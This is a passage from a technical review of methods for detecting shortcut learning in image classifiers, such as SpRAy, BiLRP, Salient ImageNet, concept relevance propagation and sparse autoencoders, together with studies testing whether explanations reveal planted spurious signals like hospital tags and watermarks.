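Reading the spectrum by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy with a score, τ, for ranking the classes. For each class, they cluster the maps in several ways and measure how far apart the clusters lie compared with the spread inside them. τ is the average of this measure over the clusterings.

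Applied to VGG16, a standard image classifier, the method turned up clusters like these:

| Class | What the images in a cluster shared |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn laptop on a white background, with different patterns on the lid |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, or a watermark in the bottom right corner |
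| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | A mannequin's head |
| Swimming trunks | A man's upper body |

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked for suspicious features by hand in the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. The score was a good guide within the top 20, which makes a high τ a good reason to inspect a class. It was close to useless in the other two sets, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained a suspicious feature, so a low τ is not a reason to trust a class.

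A person also has to judge the clusters. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of the trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies came third.

Anders and colleagues then added some of these features to every validation image to see how much accuracy dropped. Accuracy collapsed when they added a pattern of puzzle pieces from the "jigsaw puzzle" class. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, though, because a photograph with jigsaw cuts all over it arguably does show a jigsaw puzzle. The garbage truck watermark had only a slight effect, which surprised them. It had received high relevance in pictures of garbage trucks, but it rarely overrode the other evidence in pictures of something else. A heatmap can therefore suggest which features to test this way, but it can't replace the test.

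### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now use an embedding from a model that learned without class labels, such as CLIP. A shortcut in the embedding can spread to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model places two images close together. It starts from the dot product of their embeddings and divides this number among pairs of patches, one from each image:

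BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(*x*)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(*x*′))

Here Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*th number in the embedding of *x*, and ⊗ multiplies every score in the first map by every score in the second.

When BiLRP was applied to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, it traced the similarity between example pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients to text printed on both scans. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embedding had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It made no errors on the scans from one large source, all of which were negative, but on a more varied collection it raised false alarms for 40% of the 25 negative scans. An engineer could have found this gap by splitting the results by source, but BiLRP pointed to the text without source labels.

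Ordinary CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. The watermark that Anders and colleagues had found therefore affects CLIP too, apparently more than it affects a network trained with labels. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every picture in a truck classification task, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% for the classifier built on CLIP, but only from 83.8% to 83.2% for the network trained with labels. They suggest that CLIP amplifies text because text helps it match images to captions. In pictures of fish, CLIP and two other models focused on the people holding the fish.

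### Removing one patch at a time

A more direct way to measure a region's influence is to cover it and run the model again, but the grey rectangle used to cover it can itself change the prediction. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by removing parts of the image instead of covering them. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and turn each into a *token*, a list of numbers, and they can process an image with some tokens missing. For an image with 196 tokens, the method removes each one in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls.

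It then compares the influence of tokens outside the box around the object with that of tokens inside. One score divides the average influence outside by the average inside, as Bach and colleagues did with relevance. The other divides the largest outside by the largest inside. Suppose 60 tokens lie inside the box and removing any one of them lowers confidence by 0.01, while removing one watermark token outside lowers it by 0.3 and removing any of the other 135 has no effect. The average score is (0.3/136)/0.01 ≈ 0.22, which looks harmless, but the maximum score is 0.3/0.01 = 30.

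Kang and colleagues applied this to three models with the same architecture. On 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly, the mean maximum score was 0.64 for a model trained with labels, and 0.35 (DINO) and 0.68 (MAE) for two models first trained without labels. The training method therefore affects how much a model relies on the surroundings, and learning without labels doesn't always increase that reliance. The pictures with high scores also included some in which the watermark was the most influential part.

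A score above 1 doesn't prove there is a shortcut. The classes with the highest scores among correctly classified pictures included ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars, which take up very little of the image. Kang and colleagues also found boxes that covered only part of the object. The method can also miss shortcuts. A tag printed inside the box counts as part of the object. If a tag covers two tokens and either is enough for the model, removing one at a time may change nothing.

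### Properties that a map cannot show

The copyright tag was easy to recognise because it was in its own corner of the picture. If a heatmap highlights the knee joint, the model might be using the joint's width, or it might be using its brightness, sharpness or size in the frame. The map shows which pixels contributed, but all of these properties involve the same pixels, so the reader has to guess which one mattered. Someone who expects the model to examine the joint will probably find such a map reassuring.

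SpRAy can miss shortcuts based on colour. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, and in each network's training data a fifth of one digit's images had a distinctive colour. They kept separate attribution scores for each colour channel, which most heatmaps merge. SpRAy still did not reveal the shortcut for the digit 8, although that network tended to misclassify other digits as 8 when they had the colour.

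A shortcut can rely on traces that cover the whole image. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector of manufacturing defects that compares each photograph with pictures of good products. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but they also showed some unexplained relevance in the background. This background relevance came mainly from high frequencies, meaning very fine variation between neighbouring pixels. When the researchers switched to a smoother way of shrinking the photographs, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

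They found this by converting each image to frequencies and back before it entered the model. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. The method works only for a property that someone has chosen in advance, so it helps less with a shortcut that nobody suspects. Controlled tests of attribution maps therefore need to include blur and similar properties as well as visible tags.

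Researchers can also apply attribution to the concepts a network represents internally. Anders and colleagues moved towards this by running SpRAy on the network's intermediate layers. Simple artefacts such as the grey border separated best at the input, but the clusters for swimming trunks, including the one with upper bodies, separated best several layers in.

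## Inspecting the features a network has learned

A heatmap over the knee joint doesn't show whether a model responds to the joint's width or to its brightness. Looking at the network's internal units can help, because a unit that responds to brightness should also respond to other bright images. In the last layer before the answer, it is also easy to measure how much each unit matters, because the score for a class *k* is a weighted sum:

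*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ φⱼ(*x*) + *b*ₖ

Here φⱼ(*x*) is the activation of unit *j* on image *x*, *w*ₖⱼ is the unit's weight for the class, and *b*ₖ is a constant. Even if the model makes no mistakes, an auditor can list the units that contribute most to a class, look at the images that activate each one, and judge which units are unrelated to the class.

### Sorting neurons into core and spurious

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) inspected the features a network had learned for 232 ImageNet classes. Like Barlow, their method uses the neurons of a robust network, but it selects them by their contribution to the class score instead of their link to errors. For each class, they took each neuron's average activation on the images that the network assigned to that class, multiplied it by the neuron's weight for the class, and kept the five neurons with the highest results.

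Five crowd workers judged each neuron from the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. If most workers thought a neuron responded to the background or to a separate object, Singla and Feizi labelled it spurious.

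The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, and these affected 93 classes. For the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common at ranks four and five, so examining more neurons per class would probably have revealed more spurious ones.

Singla and Feizi tested whether other models rely on these features by adding noise to the regions where each neuron responded. They used noise rather than black patches because ordinary models are not trained on images with parts blacked out. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

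This test is needed because the neurons belong to the robust network, not the audited model. It can confirm that the audited model relies on a listed feature, but a shortcut that only the audited model uses would not be on the list. Singla and Feizi also warn that their approach may miss cues such as gender or race, which have no specific location in the image.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labelled regions to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested 42 pretrained models. Transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. CLIP transformers without extra training on ImageNet were also highly susceptible.

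### Pictures that contain only the spurious feature

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious feature *harmful* if it can cause a model to predict a class when the object is absent. A model might recognise a drake only when the image contains water, but not predict "drake" from water alone. In that case, water would not be a harmful feature by this definition.

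They also object to judging single neurons. Their robust ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neurons in its last layer to cover 1,000 classes, so some neurons serve several classes, and the top neurons for one class often respond to similar images. They look instead for groups of neurons that vary together. For each training image of a class, they list every neuron's contribution to the class score and subtract the class average, which gives a list *c*(*x*). They then run principal component analysis on these lists. If *v*ₗ is the direction of component *l*, the component adds

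αₗ(*x*) = (Σⱼ *v*ₗⱼ) × (*v*ₗ · *c*(*x*))

to the class score, and the score is the sum of all the αₗ plus a constant.

In a made-up example with two neurons, a picture of a bird feeder raises their contributions to the "hummingbird" score by 2 and 1 points above the class average. The components point along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), so the picture's projections onto them are 2.2 and −0.4. Each component's effect on the score is its projection times the sum of its entries. The first adds 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 points and the second adds 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, for a total of 3. The feeder's effect is spread over both neurons, but the first component captures nearly all of it.

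Neuhaus and colleagues reduced the number of components to inspect in three steps:

1. For each of the top 128 components in a class, start from a plain grey image and change it slightly to raise αₗ as much as possible.
2. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigns to the class.
3. Show a person each generated image, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps for all six.

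The person marked a component as spurious if the generated image mostly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the feature without the object. They sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by αₗ and looked through the top results. Four classifiers all labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

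The feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and appears in no other class, so relying on it may not cause any test errors.

To compare models, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, each showing the feature without the class object. They score a model by its mean AUC. The AUC for a class is the chance that the model gives a test image of that class a higher class probability than it gives a photograph with only the spurious feature, and the mean is taken over the 100 classes. A model that ignores these features should score 1.

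| Model | Training before ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | None | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, a larger version | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B, images with captions | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Even the last model ranks the wrong picture higher about 9% of the time. But these scores don't show how often a bird feeder makes a model predict "hummingbird" in practice, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers made that mistake. This selection also biases comparisons with other models against those four classifiers.

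SpuFix, the repair in the last column, subtracts any positive contribution a spurious component makes to the class score. It needs no retraining. It helped the robust network much more than the others. The components come from that network, so SpuFix has to estimate the matching directions for any other model.

Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes, including hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from their own findings, so this doesn't prove that their method finds more overall. They count 630 spurious features across 357 classes in Salient ImageNet, but its looser criteria don't require a feature to trigger the class on its own.

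### Tracing one prediction through hidden units

Both of these methods describe a class in general and use only the last layer. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain single predictions using units from any layer. Their method, *concept relevance propagation* (CRP), runs layer-wise relevance propagation but lets relevance flow only through a chosen hidden unit.

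For example, the ordinary map for the small knee network in the previous section gave 4 points to the joint and 6 to the tag. If we keep only the relevance that flows through neuron A, the joint and tag get 2 points each. Through neuron B, the joint gets 2 and the tag gets 4. The two maps add up to the original, and they show that B depends more on the tag.

Achtibat and colleagues find out what a unit responds to by collecting the images in which it has the highest relevance, rather than the highest activation. In a VGG-16 network, the images that most activated a group of filters suggested that the filters detected white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed more specifically that the network mainly used these filters to detect white strokes in written characters.

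Researchers found filters that respond to watermarks by examining a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. Switching off the 20 most relevant filters lowered the network's confidence, but the watermark wasn't decisive for the answer. Filter 361 also responded to similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. These watermarks are often so faint that a person could easily miss them. But the network also used the filter to detect a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so removing it could damage valid predictions.

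Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from an explanation if a black border around an image had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of those where it hadn't. Grad-CAM, a common type of heatmap, came second with 74.9% and 52.6%, and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. However, the participants had been told about the border, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help them find a shortcut they didn't suspect.

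### Searching neurons with words

A large network has too many units for a person to inspect one by one. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automate much of this inspection by giving every neuron an embedding. They take the images that activate a neuron most, crop them to the relevant part, pass the crops through a model like CLIP, and average the results. About 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. An engineer can then type "watermark" and find the neurons whose embeddings are closest to that word's.

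This kind of search finds watermarks only if someone thinks to look for them. To look for unexpected concepts, the user lists the valid concepts for a class and, separately, the known spurious ones. SemanticLens measures how similar each neuron is to its closest match on each list, then subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty prompt. A neuron that scores zero or below on both lists represents an unexpected concept. If it is also important for the class, a person should look at its images.

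Dreyer and colleagues found that several neurons important to an ImageNet classifier's "ox" class matched no expected concept. They looked at the images that activated these neurons and found that the neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They then audited 26 more classes and found that the classifier relied partly on spurious or background features for every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

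A network can have such a neuron even if the feature can't trigger the class. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart but no ox. When only one of these was present, the "ox" scores were almost completely separable from those of real ox pictures, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five predictions more than half the time. An audit that tested each feature separately would have missed most of this effect.

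The unexpected group can also contain neurons that are merely hard to describe. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its average embedding may not match any phrase well. Dreyer and colleagues found that such neurons were common in VGG-16, which made the model difficult to audit.

### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

Filter 361 responds to watermarks, whiskers and webs, so a person can't classify it as simply valid or spurious. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of features, of which only a few may be active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe its parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of features *z*, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂*:

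*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂),  *x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*₃

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*zᵢ*|

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most features towards zero. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest features for each input.

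Suppose a hospital tag activates two neurons equally, so that *x* = (1, 1), and every decoder direction has length 1. The autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, each with a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single feature that points along both neurons, with a value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options rebuild *x* perfectly, so the single feature is better because its penalty is lower. This should work best if the tag often activates both neurons together, because training has to find features that suit the whole dataset.

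Marks, Rager and colleagues use such features to repair classifiers in *Sparse feature circuits* (2025). Their method is called SHIFT:

1. Find the sparse features that most affect the classifier's answer.
2. Have a person look at the inputs that activate each one, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features inside the network.

Inspecting features doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance or supply examples that break it. But the repair depends on what else the model has learned. If someone switched off the tag feature, the knee model that uses the tag only for unclear images could still use evidence from the bone, while the tag-only model would have no evidence left and would need retraining. In both cases, accuracy on the original test set would probably fall, because the tag agrees with the label in 95% of those images, and an engineer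 who judged the repair by that score might undo it.

### Concepts that the model uses but the class rarely contains

SHIFT relies on a person to judge relevance. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, September 2026) presents a method intended to automate this for vision transformers. It uses a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of parts of the network at the same and later layers. The transcoder's weights show how strongly each feature can influence later features on any image.

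The method starts with the feature that most influences the score for a class. It then looks for earlier features that are strongly connected to this one but rarely active together with it in pictures of the class. Chen and colleagues treat these as spurious because the model relies on them even though they seldom accompany the object. They treat strongly connected features that are often active as causal.

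There is good evidence that the connections affect CLIP's predictions. For each of 50 classes, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly connected features with their average values. CLIP's mean accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features didn't reduce it.

There is much less evidence that the method finds shortcuts. Chen and colleagues show results for two classes, where it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both. Two known cases aren't enough to estimate how many shortcuts the method would miss or how many of its other findings would be false.

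The method also assumes that the reference pictures are unbiased. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome to avoid the bias of any one collection, but all three could share the same bias. In the knee example, 475 of the 500 arthritic images have a tag. If those 500 images were the reference set, the tag would be influential and common, so the method would classify it as causal. It could flag the tag only if someone added enough images of arthritic knees from hospitals that don't print tags.

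Bird feeders are easier to flag because most hummingbird pictures don't contain one. The method therefore works best for shortcuts that are rare in the class, and could miss those that are nearly always present. It could also flag a proper feature that is rare, such as an unusual colour of plumage. Lin and colleagues' proof implies that the method needs outside information to tell such a feature from a shortcut. This information has to come from the reference set, and choosing a suitable set takes knowledge of the task.

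False alarms could also come from the weights. Chen and colleagues warn that two features can have a large raw weight between them even if they are barely related and rarely activate together. This closely resembles the pattern the method searches for. They reduce the problem by multiplying each weight by how often the two features are active together across the data, but they don't report how many false alarms remain.

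In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues removed background features from a CLIP-based classifier on Waterbirds. They compared the features it used for birds on water and birds on land, then switched off those that appeared in only one group. Accuracy on water birds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% when they used a sparse autoencoder in the same way. Accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%.

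The researchers already knew that the background was the shortcut, so this experiment tests removing a shortcut rather than discovering one. Because both reported groups show birds on land, a change that only made the classifier more likely to answer "water bird" could also raise the first figure and slightly lower the second. Results for land birds on water would help to rule this out.

### Whether the features are real

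Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some large tests. Peng and colleagues describe a test with 113 text classification tasks, in which classifiers built on sparse features did no better than classifiers built on the language model's original activations. In another test, with 500 concepts, simple methods such as prompting were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept and at making a model write about it. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

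Peng and colleagues argue that these tests start from a known concept, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A researcher has to think of dogs before writing a prompt to check whether a text mentions them, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without being given one. They support this with studies in which researchers used sparse features to find concepts in text data that predict an outcome.

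This is a good reason to use sparse autoencoders to propose shortcuts, but it doesn't make every feature on the list meaningful. The list also depends on the training settings. In Chen and colleagues' transcoders, larger dictionaries and more active features reproduced the network's computation more accurately but were harder to interpret. Two auditors using different settings could therefore get different candidates from the same model.

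Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical test to features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and created a *knockoff* of each, an artificial feature that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. He then fitted one classifier to the real features and the knockoffs together, and compared the sizes of their weights:

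*W*ⱼ = |weight of feature *j*| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature has no link to the label, *W*ⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features far below zero therefore gives an estimate of how many far above zero are there by chance. The test picks the lowest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number with *W*ⱼ ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

This limits the expected false discovery rate to 10%. The test selected 129 features, about 25%, at a threshold of 0.158. For that to satisfy the formula, at most 11 features can have had a *W*ⱼ of −0.158 or lower.

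The test doesn't justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A feature could really detect French text and still have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. The classifier can also use only one of two similar features because it penalizes large weights. The 10% guarantee assumes that the knockoffs match the real features well, but Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero.

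The test is even less informative about shortcuts, because it measures whether a feature predicts the label, not whether the language model uses it. If every positive review in the data mentioned the same cinema, a feature for the cinema's name could easily pass even if the model did not use it.

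## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user does not know about

Heatmaps exposed the copyright tag in the horse pictures, and inspecting a network's features exposed the bird feeders. These published cases can't show how often explanations fail, because people can't report shortcuts they missed. The cases also come from specialists who were looking for shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether an engineer who is given a finished model and has no reason to suspect a shortcut would notice one from the model's explanations.

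### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying a dog's breed. In each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. A person can easily see the tag and the stripes, but the researchers class the blur as a non-visible signal.

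They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut by measuring their spurious score, the share of other images that switch to the shortcut's class when the shortcut is pasted into them. They count a model as reliant if it scores above 0.85 on one of the planted signals, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The researchers compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. On their scale, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table shows their results for the tag in the bone-age task. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

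| Question | Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map show a known tag? | Reliant model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Does the reliant model look normal when no tag is present? | Reliant and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Does a normal model look reliant? | Normal and reliant models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
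| Does a normal model's map highlight the tag? | Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it passes the gradient back through the network.)

The first row is encouraging for someone who already suspects the tag, because the reliant model's maps highlight it. But the last row shows that a highlighted tag is poor evidence of reliance. A normal model's maps also resembled the ideal map, although pasting in the tag rarely changed that model's answer. In the dog task, the normal model's gradient maps were even closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the reliant model's (0.71).

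The maps did much worse with the blur. In the bone-age task, the similarity between the reliant model's maps and the ideal map was only 0.13–0.21, so even an engineer who suspected the blur would have struggled to confirm it this way. Adebayo and colleagues note that this agrees with *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which also found attribution ineffective for non-visible signals. They also cite a similar test on text classifiers by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021). In that test, an attribution method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the dataset, so a method that passes one test with a planted shortcut may fail another.

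### Whether the maps of a reliant model look normal

The second row of the table is meant to represent the engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. If the maps from a model that relies on the tag closely resemble those from a normal model, she can't use them to detect the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from this measure that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe.

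The similarity scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. For three of the four methods, similarity was 0.35–0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the two models' maps looked quite different even with no tag in the image. Only guided backpropagation gave similar maps, and that may reflect a defect in the method. Earlier work cited in the paper found that methods of this type produce nearly the same map whatever the weights in the network's higher layers. If that happened here, the maps would look alike for any two models.

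Weak similarity doesn't prove that anyone would notice the shortcut from the maps either. Two normal models trained from different random seeds might also produce maps with a similarity of 0.37, and the measures don't include that comparison. The engineer also has only one model, so she would have to recognise that a map looks wrong without a normal model's map to compare it with.

The measure also assumes that the engineer never looks at an image containing the shortcut, which is only one sense of "unknown". But a strong shortcut is usually common in its class. In the earlier example, 475 of the 500 arthritic knee images had a tag. Someone who opened ten of those 500 at random would almost certainly see a tag, and could then notice it in the heatmap. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the copyright tag, which helps explain why researchers found it. The measure fits best when the engineer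 has images without the shortcut from one hospital and the model learned the shortcut from another hospital's images.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the bone-age model, the list of concepts consisted of the regions of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripe to the list, TCAV showed that the model depended on it. With only the medical concepts on the list, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the scores of the model that used the shortcut from those of the normal model. TCAV did not detect reliance on the blur even when the blur was on the list.

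A method called ACE needs no list of concepts because it cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. But its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. One common check is whether the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. Models with a planted shortcut did better on this check than normal models, because the top-ranked images for a tagged test image were also tagged, and all the tagged training images came from one class. An engineer who trusted the check would feel more confident in the worse model. To find the tag, she would have to pick a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images shared. InfEmbed, the clustering method described earlier, doesn't require her to pick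 an image because it starts from groups of errors, so it can help only if the shortcut causes errors.

### A study with 200 people

Similarity scores are only a stand-in for what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one randomly chosen group about the possible spurious signals and kept the other group "blinded". The median ratings were:

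| Explanation shown | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told | Reliant model, blinded | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group that did not know about the shortcut clearly rejected the model that relied on it. Among the people who knew what to look for, only those given TCAV scores did, which makes sense because TCAV gives the suspected signal its own score.

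The explanations may still have had some effect. Blinded participants gave the reliant model a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. With heatmaps and TCAV, they also gave the reliant model a lower median rating than the normal one. These differences could reflect mild suspicion, but a rating of 3 is unlikely to stop anyone from using the model, and a median on a five-point scale hides most of the detail in the ratings.

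Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The study is therefore good evidence that explanations don't protect an ordinary user, but weaker evidence about a specialist who has days to examine one model.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. To demonstrate this, they created heatmaps of pure noise, which can't contain any information about a model. Using SSIM, these scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure and 0.996 on the other two. Artificial "ideal" heatmaps, built to point to the shortcut, scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990 on the same measures. A perfect explanation and a useless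 one therefore scored about the same on the unknown-signal measure.

This is hard to square with the statement by Adebayo and colleagues that two random images have an SSIM far below 0.1. One possible reason is the scale of the pixel values. When two maps have the same average brightness and unrelated patterns, SSIM reduces to

*C* / (σ² + σ′² + *C*)

where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the two maps and *C* is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. For two strong noise patterns with a standard deviation of 0.2, the result is about 0.01. For two faint ones with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is about 0.82. A fixed scale of "weak" and "high" similarity is therefore unsafe unless the maps have similar contrast.

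Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human observer with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models on clean images and 100 on images with a planted shortcut in one class.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on new images, using explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

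The *explainer divergence score* is the classifier's accuracy. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and suggests the explanations contain no usable information about the shortcut. The noise heatmaps scored 0.512.

They applied this to two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, where the shortcut was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
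|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Influential training images | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier recognised a model that relied on a shortcut from its heatmaps almost every time. Its accuracy was between 0.984 and 1.00 even for images that had no shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about a shortcut in a form that people can't perceive.

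This fits the weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured on untagged images. The maps of models that rely on the shortcut differ from those of normal models, but people don't know what the difference means.

However, the classifier learned from 70 models with exactly the same shortcut as the models it was tested on, and an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have such models. To build this kind of classifier for the knee model, someone would have to train dozens of models that rely on a hospital tag, and anyone who could do that would already suspect the tag. The scores would be more useful if a classifier trained on models that rely on squares could also recognise models that rely on stripes, but these experiments did not test that.

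The classifier may also be detecting heatmap differences unrelated to how much the models use the shortcut, since the two sets of models learned from different images. Cardozo and colleagues have no clear explanation for why extracted concepts scored above 0.5 on unrelated images without the shortcut, but they suggest that a shortcut may affect how a model represents other classes.

### Recovering the affected images with SpRAy

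SpRAy clusters heatmaps and leaves a person to interpret the groups, so it doesn't need examples of models that rely on a shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested how well it can identify the images that break a planted correlation. Many methods for repairing a model need this information, but few datasets include it.

They made the test deliberately hard. Apart from one real medical collection, each dataset had only 1,000 images for training and validation, in two equal classes. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images, which left 10 exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and only the other had 10 exceptions. The five datasets were:

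- **Squares:** drawings in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **CelebA Smiling:** portraits of smiling and unsmiling people, with a watermark whose opacity is the shortcut.
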